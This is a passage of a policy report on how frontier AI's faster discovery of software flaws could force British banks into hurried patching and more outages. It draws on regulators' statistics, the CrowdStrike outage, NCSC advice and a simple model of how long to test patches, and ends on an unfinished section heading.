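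Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the model typically needed about 15 hours and $168 of computing to complete a test on a simulated network built by AISI. AISI had spent five months building the network and expected it to last much longer as a test. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier simulated networks.

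The task was easier than a real attack by a member of the public because AISI switched off the models' safeguards, again no security team was watching, and a mistake in the set-up gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) pointed out. A well-defended bank would be a harder target, but these results don't show how much harder.

Tests on real products bear more directly on the search for unknown flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared two OpenAI models on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, against 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39% of the hard ones, against 17%. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite".

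Similar abilities were also spreading to open-weight models, which people can download and run without the developer's supervision. In July AISI found that two of the best, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A full-length test on one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek V4-Pro was less capable, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. If the same lag applied to Mythos, an open model would have matched its April abilities between August and November 2026.

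## Why repairing software quickly can cause outages

Each time a developer repairs a flaw that an AI model has found, every bank that runs the software has to install the repair. A hurried repair can break things, but the figures the authorities have published support a weaker claim than Woods's statement that patching is "the main driver of outages".

### A patch's route through a bank

Suppose the volunteers who maintain the payment library publish a corrected version. Someone at the bank has to notice it and then find every system that contains the library. This takes minutes if the bank has a good inventory, but otherwise staff may spend days asking colleagues and suppliers. When the FCA reviewed how financial firms change their technology, it found that most could not see all the changes their suppliers made, according to Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing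 technology change* (2021). A bank in a hurry may update the copies it knows about and miss one inside a supplier's product. Two programs that exchange payment files would then be running different versions of the library.

Staff then decide how urgent the patch is, a step known as triage. They ask whether an attacker could reach the system from outside, whether anyone has a working exploit, and what the bank would lose. Answering these questions takes time and judgement. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, usually announces fewer than five vulnerabilities a month, but its May 2026 update covered 26 publicly recorded vulnerabilities and 75 security issues (UK Finance, 2026). An engineer who could assess five carefully may be tempted to sort dozens by severity score instead. AI models tend to score flaws higher than the software's own maintainers do, so the bank may rush a patch that could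 have waited a month.

The bank next tests the change on a copy of its systems. Regression tests check that everything that worked before still works, and integration tests check that the library can still exchange files with the programs around it. All the firms in the FCA's review ran both, but many relied on people to carry out the tests and check the results. Extra staff can speed up some of this work, but two days of testing will still miss a fault that appears only in the month-end payroll run. The copy also doesn't exactly match the live systems. In the 2025 speech published by the Bank of England, the Financial Policy Committee member described back-office systems that look harmless but support much of a firm's business. Testers may find such a connection if they have a week, but in an afternoon they will probably test only the obvious ones.

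At many firms a committee called a change advisory board then approves the release. These boards approved more than 90% of the major changes they reviewed, which led the FCA to suggest that they work more like air traffic control than quality control. Scheduling changes is still useful, because if engineers update the payment library and move a database on the same night, and payments stop, they won't know which change to undo. When there are more urgent patches, engineers have to install more of them on the same night.

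During the release, engineers install the new version and usually restart the system. A restart can reveal old problems unrelated to the patch, such as a setting that somebody corrected months ago on the running system but never saved. Banks prefer to do this at night or at the weekend, when fewer customers are using the system, but they may have to install an urgent patch sooner.

After installing a patch, staff watch for errors and compare the number of payments with a normal day. These checks miss some failures. For example, the new library might drop one field from one type of file, and nobody would know until a customer complained. A team with six more patches to install that evening will stop watching sooner.

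If an update goes wrong, the bank can restore the old version, unless the new one has already stored data in a form that the old one cannot read. Withdrawing a security patch is riskier than withdrawing most other changes, such as a new app feature, because it reopens a hole that criminals have by then read about. The bank then has to choose between leaving the service broken and leaving it open to attack.

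### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

The best-known bad update of recent years came from CrowdStrike, a security company. Its Falcon product watches computers for signs of attack, using a sensor that runs deep inside Windows. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a small file that crashed Windows machines around the world. The company's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) said the file was meant to gather data on new threats. Clarke (2024), in *What does the CrowdStrike outage teach us about operational resilience?*, put the number of affected machines at 8.5 million, including some in airports, hospitals and banks.

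CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a miscount. One component checked the file on the assumption that the sensor would supply 21 values, but the component that used the file received only 20. Earlier files had allowed any value in the 21st position, so the software never needed to look there. The July file required a specific value in that position, a case nobody had written a test for. When the software tried to read the missing value, it read past the end of the list into other memory and crashed Windows.

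The file was not a patch for a vulnerability, so this is not a direct example of what Woods described. The important similarity is that CrowdStrike sends out such files quickly to keep up with attackers. But a bank can normally test a patch before installing it, whereas CrowdStrike's customers had no chance to test this file before it arrived, because they could delay new versions of the sensor but not these files.

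CrowdStrike replaced the update file after 78 minutes, but many of the machines it had already crashed could not stay on long enough to download the replacement, so technicians had to repair them one at a time. About 99% of Windows sensors were online again by 29 July, according to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024).

The FCA's *CrowdStrike outage* reported "minimal consumer harm", though the effect on firms' operations varied. Firms that had already mapped their important business services knew what to restore first. Some of the affected firms also provided services to other regulated firms, which spread the disruption. The FCA advised firms to test updates before installing them and to consider releasing them to one group of users at a time. It is reassuring that British banks could absorb one such event, but they had months to recover before anything similar happened, whereas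 Woods was worried about a steady supply of urgent updates.

### Is patching "the main driver of outages"?

Woods may have relied on supervisory information that the PRA does not publish. The public evidence comes mostly from the FCA and concerns "change", which includes patches, new features, replacement hardware and moves to new systems.

Failed IT changes caused 20% of the operational incidents that firms reported to the FCA between October 2017 and September 2018, according to The Investment Association (2021). In 2019, they caused 17% of nearly 1,000 "material incidents", according to Moyle, Traill and Tyndall (2021) in *Implementing Technology Change Successes and Pitfalls in Financial Services*.

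The FCA's 2021 review examined more than a million changes that a sample of firms made in 2019. The firms averaged about 35,000 changes each, and maintenance and upkeep made up the largest share, according to Lambert (2021) in *FCA Highlights Risks of Technological Change*. No incident followed 98.4% of the changes. The rest led to more than 13,700 incidents, and 14% of those affected customers, or fewer than two for every thousand changes.

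The figures on severity are the best support for Woods. Changes caused only 7.4% of all incidents that affected customers, but 24% of the incidents that firms classed as high severity, so a failed change is more likely than other problems to be severe. In its announcement of the review, the FCA called failed changes "one of the main causes" of disruption. Its figures support that claim, but not the stronger one Woods made.

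More recently, the FCA's *Operational Incident and Third Party Reporting* (2026), published two months before Woods spoke, named third parties as the top root cause of incidents. Firms had reported 5,313 incidents since 2021, according to the FCA's *Information on third-party and cloud service incidents* (2026), its answer to a freedom of information request. Of these, 1,421 (27%) were third-party failures, including 391 cyber-attacks.

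That leaves 1,030 supplier failures without a published cause, some of which were probably botched updates like CrowdStrike's. If the FCA sorted incidents by what went wrong instead of by whose system failed, changes to systems might be the most common cause, but outsiders cannot check this. The FCA's *Information on cyber security* (2025) describes a broad "Technology" category that includes poor change management, delayed payments and database faults, and it lists no category for patches.

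The figures that banks gave Parliament have the same weakness. In early 2025 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked nine banks and building societies about their IT failures. They reported at least 158 incidents and 803 hours of unplanned outages between January 2023 and February 2025, or about five hours per incident, according to Cyprus Mail's *Britain's top banks clocked up 33 days worth of IT glitches* (2025). The average length varied widely between banks. City AM's *Natwest, Barclays, HSBC lead months worth of online banking outages* reported that HSBC had 32 incidents totalling 176 hours, while NatWest had 13 totalling 194 hours.

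ICAEW's *Resilience of banking* reports that the two explanations banks gave most often were supplier problems and planned upgrades or changes. Banks also cited coding errors, human error, lack of capacity and attacks that flood a service with traffic. Change is again near the top of the list, but a planned upgrade is often not a security patch.

The totals also omit the failure at Barclays that began on 31 January 2025, as Financial Institutions News' *Bank IT outages of over 800 hours in 2 years* (2025) pointed out. During it, 56% of the bank's online payments failed. Barclays blamed "severe degradation" in the performance of its mainframe, the large central computer that processes transactions, according to FStech's *Top UK banks accumulate 33 days’ worth of IT disruption*. This explanation leaves open whether a recent change caused the degradation.

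TSB's 2018 outage followed a change very different from a patch. In April that year, the bank moved its customers' accounts from the computers of its former owner, Lloyds, to a new system over a single weekend. Many of its 5.2 million customers could not access their money, and TSB did not return to normal until December. The PRA and the FCA later fined it £48.65 million. A patch alters a small part of a working system, and the old version can usually be restored if the patch fails. TSB replaced nearly everything at once and had no easy way back. It was also working to its own schedule rather than rushing to fix a newly published flaw. Statistics on failed changes include both migrations and patches, but AI models finding more flaws would not directly cause more migrations.

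The FCA's review supports this distinction, since major changes were twice as likely as standard ones to cause an incident. But it also found that emergency changes, the ones firms make in the greatest hurry, caused incidents less often than ordinary changes, which is awkward for Woods. The FCA did not know why the rate was lower, but suggested that an incident might already be open when staff make an emergency change, or that staff might be more alert to the risks.

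If alertness is the reason, banks can't rely on it in many emergencies at once, because they can't put their best engineers on forty urgent repairs. UK Finance expected faster patching to bring "change fatigue, testing constraints and outages". On the other hand, firms that released smaller changes more often had higher success rates, according to Regulation Tomorrow. Frequent practice may make a bank better at changing its systems, although well-run banks may simply release changes more often and also succeed more often. Firms that relied heavily on old technology had more failed changes and more emergency ones, and only 8% of the firms surveyed had no old technology.

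On the public evidence, Woods's wording is too strong. Changes of all kinds are among the main causes of outages and cause a large share of the serious ones, but it is unknown how many of those outages come from security patches. His forecast could still be right, because it requires only that patches sometimes fail and that their number rises greatly.

The Bank of England has since made the argument in this weaker form. In *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier*, sent to the chair of the Treasury Committee on 9 July 2026, Bailey (2026) wrote that a larger flow of vulnerabilities could threaten the whole system even if no criminal used them, because firms and suppliers would have to install and check changes much faster and more often, which raises the risk of errors and outages. Two days earlier, the Bank had written in its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that the risk rises if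 firms do not manage change effectively. The Bank did not rank patching above other causes in either document.

New reporting rules that start on 18 March 2027 may provide better evidence. Firms will have to report an update that goes wrong if the effects are serious enough. A routine update that goes to plan will not count as an incident, even if it temporarily interrupts a service.

### The NCSC's patch wave

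On 1 May, in the NCSC's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* (2026), Whitehouse forecast a patch wave that would affect every layer of an organisation's technology. Woods was talking about what happens to banks that keep pace with patching, whereas the NCSC was mainly concerned about organisations that patch too slowly. Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*, later summed up the NCSC's warning as one about failing to keep pace.

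The NCSC advised organisations to start with systems that face the internet, then work inwards to cloud services and their own computers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”*. Attackers can try to exploit a flaw in a bank's public website from anywhere, but they normally have to break into the bank's network before they can exploit one in an internal accounting program. The bank can therefore spend longer testing a repair to the accounting program before installing it.

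The NCSC also wanted organisations to turn on automatic updates wherever they could and to use hot patching, which iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'* described as updating without a restart or other interruption. Hot patching replaces a running program's code in memory. It does not suit every repair, and a patch that changes how a program organises its data may still need a restart.

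The NCSC suggested ranking updates by risk when an organisation cannot automate them. One method it recommended, according to Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns*, is Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorisation. Staff answer a few questions, such as whether anyone is already exploiting the flaw and how exposed the system is, and use the answers to decide whether to act at once, act soon, wait for the next scheduled update or do nothing for now. This suits a bank better than a severity score alone, because a severe flaw may be able to wait if no outsider can reach the machine.

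The NCSC told organisations to replace systems that no longer receive patches or get them back under support, especially those exposed to the internet. In a passage quoted by Computer Weekly, Whitehouse said larger organisations should also check that their suppliers, including open-source projects, are ready. Lionel Litty of Menlo Security added that organisations should look at containment, which limits the damage from flaws they have not yet patched.

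This is sensible advice, but two parts of it carry the risk that Woods described. Automatic updates save a bank time, but they can also send a faulty file to all its computers before anyone has checked it. Replacing an unsupported system removes flaws that nobody will ever patch, but it is a major change, closer to what TSB attempted than to updating a software library. A bank that replaced several old systems in one year because of the patch wave would make more of the changes most likely to fail.

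### How long should a bank wait?

A simple model shows why repairing software quickly can cause more outages even when a bank does everything right. The model is this report's own, and its numbers are invented.

Suppose a bank tests a patch for *t* days before installing it. Longer testing finds more faults, so the chance that the patch causes an outage falls with *t*, as p₀·exp(−t/τ). Here p₀ is the chance of an outage with no testing, and every τ days of testing cut that chance to about 37% of what it was. An outage costs the bank L_o.

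While the bank tests, it is exposed. Each day there is a small chance, λ, that an attacker uses the flaw to break in, which costs L_b. The expected loss from a patch is therefore:

p₀·L_o·exp(−t/τ) + λ·L_b·t

Another day of testing lowers the first term and raises the second. At the beginning testing finds many faults, so waiting is worth it. Later it finds few, while the daily risk of a break-in stays the same. The best moment to install the patch is when the gain from one more day exactly equals that day's risk, which gives:

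t* = τ·ln(p₀·L_o / (λ·τ·L_b))

Suppose τ is 5 days, p₀ is 5%, λ is 0.00001 a day, and a break-in causes 20 times the loss of an outage. The best wait is then about 20 days. With that wait, 0.1% of patches cause an outage, so a bank that installs 1,000 patches a year has about one such outage a year.

If AI makes flaws easier to exploit and λ rises tenfold, the best wait before patching falls to about 8 days, and 1% of patches fail. The bank then has ten outages a year instead of one, even though its staff are just as careful and its software is just as good.

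The bank is still right to hurry. If it kept testing for 20 days, it would have one outage and about two break-ins a year, for a total loss of 40. By hurrying, it has ten outages and 0.8 break-ins, for a loss of 26. Its customers see more disruption, and most of them never learn about the break-ins that hurrying prevented. If the number of patches also triples, the bank has thirty outages a year.

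Substituting t* into the formula for failures shows that, at the best wait, the chance that a patch fails is λ·τ·L_b/L_o. Failures therefore rise in proportion to λ, which explains the tenfold rise, until λ reaches 0.0005 a day, fifty times its original value. Beyond that point the bank should install patches without testing them, and 5% will fail.

Real patches are less predictable than the model assumes. The daily risk jumps when somebody publishes an exploit, and some faults appear only when real customers use the system, however long the bank tests. Still, the FCA's figures suggest that the model's failure rates are roughly realistic. In its sample, 1.6% of changes led to an incident, and fewer than 0.2% led to one that affected customers.

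### What staged release and hot patching change

In a staged release, the bank installs the patch on a few machines and watches them before patching the rest. If the patch is faulty, it affects fewer customers, so L_o is smaller. Hot patching removes the restart and the failures that restarts cause, so p₀ is smaller. Automated tests find faults sooner, which lowers τ. But if the same testers have to test many more patches, each test takes longer and τ rises.

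The table applies each of these to a bank that installs 1,000 patches a year and faces the higher risk of attack. In each case, the bank chooses the best time to wait before installing a patch, given its new circumstances.

| Change at the bank | Best wait (days) | Failed patches a year | Break-ins a year | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 | 10 | 0.8 | 26 |
| Staged release halves the cost of an outage | 4.6 | 20, each half as costly | 0.5 | 19 |
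| Hot patching halves the chance of failure before testing | 4.6 | 10 | 0.5 | 19 |
| Tests find faults twice as fast | 5.8 | 5 | 0.6 | 17 |
| Overloaded testers take twice as long | 9.2 | 20 | 0.9 | 38 |

Staged release makes the bank safer but increases the number of outages. Because each outage does less harm, the bank can install patches sooner, and it uses the whole benefit to shorten the time it is exposed. A regulator who counted incidents would think the bank had got worse. The total harm from outages starts to fall only when staging cuts the harm from each one by more than four-fifths, because by then the bank is already installing patches on the first day and cannot go faster. The model also slightly overstates the benefit of staged release, since the last machines to receive the patch stay exposed while engineers watch the first ones.

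Hot patching leaves the number of failures unchanged for a similar reason. Hot patches can still contain mistakes, and because they are safer to begin with, the bank tests them for less time. Hot patching also spares customers planned interruptions, which the model leaves out. That may be its main attraction for a bank that has to patch every few days.

Only faster testing reduces both outages and break-ins. This fits the FCA's finding that firms with automated releases and frequent changes had higher success rates. Simmons & Simmons reported that 78% of the firms that released changes at least weekly had mostly or fully automated the process. The benefit of faster testing also suggests that a patch wave is most dangerous when a bank has far more to test but the same number of testers, as in the last row of the table.

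Banks that use the same software could install each patch one after another, so that a fault would show up at one bank before it reached the others. But each bank would prefer that another went first, and the last banks to install the patch would be running software with a publicly known flaw while they waited.

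## What Woods wanted banks to do, and why he did not propose AI rules

On 11 May Woods advised banks to improve basic cyber hygiene, respond faster, and make more use of AI-driven defences. He gave more detail on 4 June in an interview with the *Financial Times*, which National Technology News and Traders Union's *UK banking regulator flags AI cyber risk as top threat for lenders* summarised. He called the cyber risk from AI "unsettled" and thought active conflicts and hostile actors were making it worse. Even so, he did not want the PRA to write rules on how banks use AI.

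### Cyber hygiene

Cyber hygiene is routine security work, such as keeping an inventory of systems, updating software and controlling who can log in to what. It helps even against a model like Mythos because an attacker usually needs to exploit several weaknesses in a row.

Firms told the FCA, which published their experiences with frontier AI on 2 September, that the models can combine security flaws that are each rated as minor. For example, an attacker might enter a bank through a flaw in a little-used web page, find the password to a test account that somebody should have deleted years ago, and use that account to open a server that can send payment instructions. Each weakness might have a low severity score, but the bank needs to remove only one of them to stop the attack. If it had deleted the test account, the attacker would have been stuck on the web page, even if nobody at the bank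 knew about the flaw there.

Good hygiene also gives a bank more time to test patches. If tighter access controls halve the daily chance that an attacker breaks in through an unpatched flaw, then in the simple model of how long a bank should wait, a bank facing the higher risk of attack can test each patch for about 11.5 days instead of 8. Its outages from failed patches fall from ten a year to five, and break-ins fall from 0.8 a year to 0.6.

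Banks have heard this advice for years, and those that haven't followed it often have a reason. An account that looks abandoned may run a job on the last night of each quarter, so deleting it can cause an outage. Banks also cannot clean up their suppliers' systems. The FCA reported that frontier AI was exposing weaknesses in firms' access controls, their maps of which systems depend on which, and their processes for fixing flaws. It gave no figures, so it is hard to tell how common these weaknesses are.

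### Faster response

The report of the May speech did not specify what banks should respond to faster. In June, Woods said he wanted banks to install significantly more patches, and to install them significantly faster. To make this possible, he said they should sort their systems to find the riskier open-source code and reorder their technology programmes to make room for the work.

A bank could rank its open-source components by asking whether each one reads files or messages from outsiders, whether an important business service would stop if it failed, and whether anyone still maintains it. The payment library would rank near the top, while a component that draws charts for internal reports could wait. If staff do this in advance, they can decide within minutes what to patch first when a flaw appears.

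Reordering programmes is harder, because the engineers who would test the extra patches already have other work. Delaying a new app feature probably does little harm, but delaying the replacement of an old system is riskier, since firms that rely heavily on old technology have more failed changes. A bank that keeps moving engineers from replacing an old system to patching it may never replace it. Neither summary of the interview reports which projects Woods would have banks delay.

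Woods's own reasoning implies that this advice would cause more outages, even if it reduced a bank's total losses. A bank that followed it might therefore look worse to its customers.

The FCA asked firms to consider whether they could deal with flaws faster "without creating operational instability", and where the work would get stuck. It suggested looking at the people who check findings, the engineers, patch testing, the approval of emergency changes and the evidence that a repair has worked. Firms said they were finding flaws faster than they could deal with them. Even if experts discarded a large share of what the models reported, enough real flaws could remain to strain the repair teams.

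A bank can also respond faster by restoring services sooner after a failure. Bailey told MPs in July that the Bank was considering whether to expect more of the systems behind services critical to financial stability. One option was a "bare metal rebuild", in which a bank reinstalls everything on empty machines in an isolated environment. Another was a stand-in facility that provides a minimum level of service while the main system is down. Both could shorten the outage after a bad patch, though neither would prevent one. A stand-in facility would also need patching.

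### AI-driven defences

AI can help a bank find its own flaws, notice attacks and respond to them, according to *When machines attack* (Yong, 2026), a paper for the Bank for International Settlements. The best public account of how British banks are trying to do this comes from the Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum. The Bank of England launched the forum in July so that the most important UK banks and providers of financial infrastructure could compare their experiences (Bank of England, *Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum (FAISF)*, 2026). The FCA, the Treasury and the NCSC also take part.

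In September the Bank of England summarised the forum's discussions of "harnesses". A harness is everything around a model that shapes how a bank uses it, including its tools, data, working environment and limits. The Bank's *Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that the benefits may depend as much on the harness as on the model.

Suppose a bank wants to check the program that reads its payment files. The harness gives the model a copy of the code in a sealed test environment and a description of the other systems the program exchanges data with. One agent looks for memory errors, and another looks for ways to see another customer's account. The agents check each other's findings, and a separate tool tries to reproduce them. A person then decides which findings matter and passes them to the engineers responsible for the program. The harness also limits who can use the model, what the model can access,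 and what it can do without approval.

A bank can buy a harness or build one. A vendor's product may fit the model closely, but the bank may not be able to see how it works or adapt it to its own systems. Building a harness gives the bank more control but requires engineers to maintain it. Some firms can add a layer of software that coordinates several models and lets them replace one with another, which would help a bank that might lose access to its preferred model.

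The hardest choice is how much information to give the model. It works better with the bank's source code, a list of its systems and the design of its security, but a criminal who took over the harness would then get all of these along with a powerful model. The bank can withhold its most sensitive code, but then the model can't search the code that matters most.

Firms are experimenting with isolated copies of their systems because they generally consider it riskier to connect a model to the live ones, especially a model without the usual safeguards against hacking. This protects customers from the model's mistakes, but the model will miss any flaw that exists only in the live systems.

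Even with a very good harness, a bank still has to make the repairs. The Bank of England listed false alarms and the capacity of repair teams among the main limits on using AI more widely, and noted that some suppliers have fewer engineers than the banks they serve. If a bank uses AI only to find flaws, it will have more patches to install, which raises the chance of the outages Woods predicted. It might do better to use AI to write and run tests, because faster testing reduces both outages and break-ins in the simple model.

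### Which British banks could use Mythos?

When Woods recommended AI-driven defences, British banks were still waiting for Mythos. Bailey complained about the delay later that month and thought the US administration was causing it. Reuters reported that the administration had been arguing with Anthropic over limits on the military's use of its models.

In the week of Woods's June interview, Anthropic said it would extend access from about 50 mostly American companies to 150 organisations in 15 countries. Woods expected some UK banks to be among them. Neither summary of the interview names any, and it is unclear which British banks received the model or when.

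Their access may not have lasted, either. According to an opinion article in IT Brief UK, the US government later put export controls on Mythos that effectively shut it down, then lifted them. On 9 July Bailey told MPs that access to the most powerful models was still restricted, and defended some restriction as a way of managing the risk. That defence is compatible with his complaint in May if he wanted access limited to a short list of users that included British banks.

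The delay probably did less damage than Bailey suggested. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos in AISI's spring tests, and firms told the FCA that the choice of model mattered less than the tools, controls and people around it. British banks also benefited when American companies used Mythos to find and fix flaws in software they both use. But the banks missed the chance to run Mythos on their own private code, which outsiders could not search for them.

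### Why Woods did not want AI rules

In the June interview, Woods said AI was changing too fast for PRA rules on how banks use it to be "plausible", according to National Technology News. Financial rules take a long time; the operational resilience rules, for example, gave firms three years to show they could comply. If the PRA wrote detailed rules for today's AI agents on that timetable, banks would be using very different agents by the deadline.

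*UK banks, sector supervisors eye AI cyber risks amid resistance to regulate* (Gerace, Roux and Figueiredo, 2026) reported that, for the same reason as Woods, neither the Bank nor the FCA wanted to regulate AI in the sector. Bailey said in April that if regulators act too early, they may miss the target or distort the technology's development, but if they act too late, "things can get out of control" (*Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn*, The Irish Times, 2026).

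Banks' use of AI is already regulated, however. The PRA calls its approach "technology-agnostic", meaning that its rules specify the result a bank must achieve, whatever technology it uses. If an AI agent breaks a payment system, the bank has to restore it within the same impact tolerance as if an engineer had broken it. In 2023 the PRA also issued principles for managing model risk, written partly with AI in mind.

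Rules on banks' use of AI would also have done little about the disruption Woods predicted in May. They wouldn't restrain criminals, and most of the extra patches would be needed because people had found flaws in software that banks share with everyone else. Strict rules might also slow down banks' defences. They would be more useful for preventing outages caused by a bank's own AI agent, but the resilience rules already cover those.

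Woods said the PRA would become more concerned if banks began to rely on AI for crucial decisions about capital and risk-taking, rather than for customer service or catching criminals. A model that underestimates loan losses could leave a bank with too little capital, which is more serious than a chatbot annoying customers. If several banks used the same model, they could all make the same mistake. Woods did not promise to write rules if banks began to rely on AI in this way.

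### The Treasury Committee's case for acting sooner

Politicians were pushing the regulators in two directions. In January the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, and two other ministers had asked the Bank and the PRA to publish a plan for enabling safe AI innovation and to report annually on how their approach had helped AI-driven growth. The House of Commons Treasury Committee had accused the Bank of taking a "wait and see" approach to AI in finance.

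The Committee wanted the Bank and the FCA to run stress tests designed for AI. It also wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud companies as "critical third parties" by the end of 2026, which would let financial regulators oversee the services those companies provide to the sector.

The Bank answered both groups on 1 April, six days before Anthropic announced Mythos. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, wrote to the ministers with Woods (Breeden and Woods, 2026) and to the Committee on her own. Large parts of the two letters are the same, but the Bank told ministers that AI would be "a key topic of exploration" when supervisors talked to firms, and promised MPs "exploration and scrutiny".

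Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, rejected the charge of taking a "wait and see" approach and listed the Bank's work on AI, which included surveys, roundtables, a consortium with industry and research on how AI agents might trade. CMORG's AI Taskforce had also published two scenarios of AI-assisted attacks for firms to rehearse, and the Bank was working to add AI to its cyber tests. Breeden said that firms were not yet using advanced AI in a way that threatened the financial system, though the risks could grow rapidly.

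The list is good evidence that the Bank had not ignored AI, but it is a less convincing answer to the Committee because most of the items are forms of monitoring. For example, the Bank and the FCA survey firms' use of AI only every two years. At the pace AISI estimated in February, the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete would double about five times between surveys.

Breeden and Woods also told ministers that most participants in the Bank's roundtables saw no need yet for detailed AI rules or guidance. The participants were regulated firms, which seldom ask for more regulation. Some of their other comments, however, support the Committee. According to the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), several participants said that their usual way of checking models would not be sustainable as generative AI and agents spread. That method relies on understanding how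 a model turns inputs into outputs, which is much harder with the new systems. Participants also questioned whether a human could stay "in the loop" when agents act on their own.

The existing approach is less neutral about technology than the Bank suggested, since some of it works best for models that people can take apart and understand. But the participants' remedy was to put more weight on testing, monitoring and limiting what AI systems do, which the PRA could ask for without writing a separate AI rulebook. According to CMS's *The Mills Review*, a report that the FCA published in July similarly found the existing framework broadly sound but likely to come under strain. Freshfields' *The Mills Review* (2026) reports that the review did not propose AI-specific regulation.

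Meg Hillier, who chairs the Committee, gave the Bank some credit for its April letter and directed most of her criticism at the Treasury. The Star's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) quotes her as saying that the powers over critical third parties were "sitting unused while we remain vulnerable". Lucy Rigby, the Treasury minister, replied that the government expected to make its first decisions that year. By 9 July Bailey expected the first designations within days. Designations would help if a supplier's service failed, but would not stop criminals from misusing an AI company's model.

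The Committee had a stronger case than Woods's answer about speed suggests. Rapid change is a good reason not to write detailed rules about a particular kind of AI, but the Bank can redesign its stress tests each time, so speed is a poor reason to delay them. The Bank has since agreed to include threats from frontier AI in its 2027 operational resilience stress test, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). That meets only part of the Committee's request, which was about market shocks, such as many trading agents selling at once.

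The authorities may also tighten the rules on cyber security without regulating AI itself. The Bank and the PRA planned a consultation on managing cyber risk that would consider frontier AI. In *Frontier AI and cyber resilience*, the law firm TLT took the September publications by the Bank and the FCA as a sign that supervisors' expectations could become stricter, though the publications introduced no new rules.

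By August, Bailey was also concerned about the companies that make the models. He wrote that month that many jurisdictions lacked protocols for managing the development, release and deployment of frontier AI, The National (2026) reported. The PRA could not provide those protocols by making rules for banks.

### The PRA's own staff and technology

If the PRA relies on supervisors' judgement instead of detailed AI rules, its supervisors have to understand the technology. Woods told the *Financial Times* that he regretted not "pushing harder" to modernise the PRA's own technology earlier. In January he had told MPs, in the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), that he would pursue technology and data further if he had more time in the job.

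The PRA was cutting about 150 jobs, or 10% of its staff, through voluntary redundancies to help pay for technology, including AI. It was already exploring language models that could extract data and let supervisors ask questions in ordinary English. These may save hours of reading, but supervisors still have to question a bank's engineers and judge whether they can patch systems quickly without breaking them.

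Woods had reminded MPs in January of the danger of too little supervision. When Royal Bank of Scotland failed in the financial crisis, he said, "basically two people" were doing the PRA's job there, compared with a team of roughly 20 for HSBC today. A 10% cut would not bring staffing close to the RBS level. The greater risk may be that staff who understand both banking and AI choose to leave, because they can easily find work elsewhere.

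## The joint statement of 15 May and how far Woods's remarks framed it

On Friday 15 May, four days after Woods spoke, the Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury issued a joint statement on frontier AI and cyber resilience. It is about 600 words long and applies to all regulated financial firms and to market infrastructure such as payment systems and clearing houses. Much of it resembles the advice Woods had given. The statement covers his most unusual point, that repairs themselves cause outages, in eight words.

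### What the authorities asked of firms

The authorities began by stating, in the copy on the FCA's website, that current models "are already exceeding what a skilled practitioner could achieve" in cyber work, and that they work faster, more cheaply and at greater scale. They cited no tests and named no models, although MLex linked the statement to Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in its summary.

By then, good evidence supported the claim about speed and cost, such as Anthropic's cheap search of OpenBSD. The claim about skill goes further than the evidence. Mythos had taken over AISI's simulated company network in only some of its attempts, and the test did not require it to stay hidden, as a skilled human attacker must. It would have been safer to write that the best models beat skilled people at some cyber tasks. Banks would still have had to respond in much the same way, because a flaw in shared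 software needs a patch whether a person or a model finds it.

The authorities then said that malicious use of these models could harm firms' safety and soundness, customers, market integrity and financial stability. These are the things the authorities exist to protect, so any of a bank's supervisors could take an interest in how well it is coping.

The rest of the statement covers five areas, starting with governance and strategy. The authorities want boards and senior managers to understand the risks well enough to set the firm's direction and oversee the people who control those risks. Spending should reflect the new threat, particularly where a firm still runs systems that their makers no longer support. A bank's board might ask how many important business services depend on such systems, and what replacing them would cost. Firms should also consider whether they have the right insurance,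 though a payout would only help cover the costs of a disruption and would not prevent late payments, such as wages.

The authorities want firms to sort, rank and repair vulnerabilities "more quickly, more frequently, and at scale", with automation where appropriate. A bank that installs most updates once a month would need to be able to install some within days, and to cope when many arrive together. The authorities set no deadline, but CMORG's guidance in June was more specific and referred to days rather than weeks.

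The section on third parties covers suppliers and open-source software. Firms should know which outside applications, libraries and services are connected to their networks, and monitor them. They should also be ready to repair large numbers of flaws that other people find. This last request matters most for a patch wave. If an American company runs Mythos on a shared operating system and reports forty flaws, a British bank using that system has forty repairs to make. The bank has no contract with the volunteers who maintain the payment library, so it needs its own record of where the library runs and staff who can update it.

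On protection, the authorities ask firms for effective controls on access, networks and data, which limit how many systems an attacker's model can reach and how much damage it can do if it gets in. The authorities also suggest that firms consider automated and AI-enabled defences that can keep up with AI-driven attacks.

On response and recovery, the authorities want firms to restore services quickly. They refer firms to an earlier joint publication, the Bank of England's *Effective practices* (2025), which describes what regulators had seen firms do well. Most of the examples came from large, complex firms. Regulation Tomorrow (2025) reports that the most mature of these firms had considered impact tolerances that cover the value and volume of business affected as well as the length of the disruption.

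Such measures would help with the kind of disruption Woods had in mind. A two-hour failure at noon on payday delays far more payments than one at three in the morning, and a limit based on time alone treats them the same. But a limit on the number of delayed payments, like any impact tolerance, applies to one disruption at a time.

### Does the statement bind anyone?

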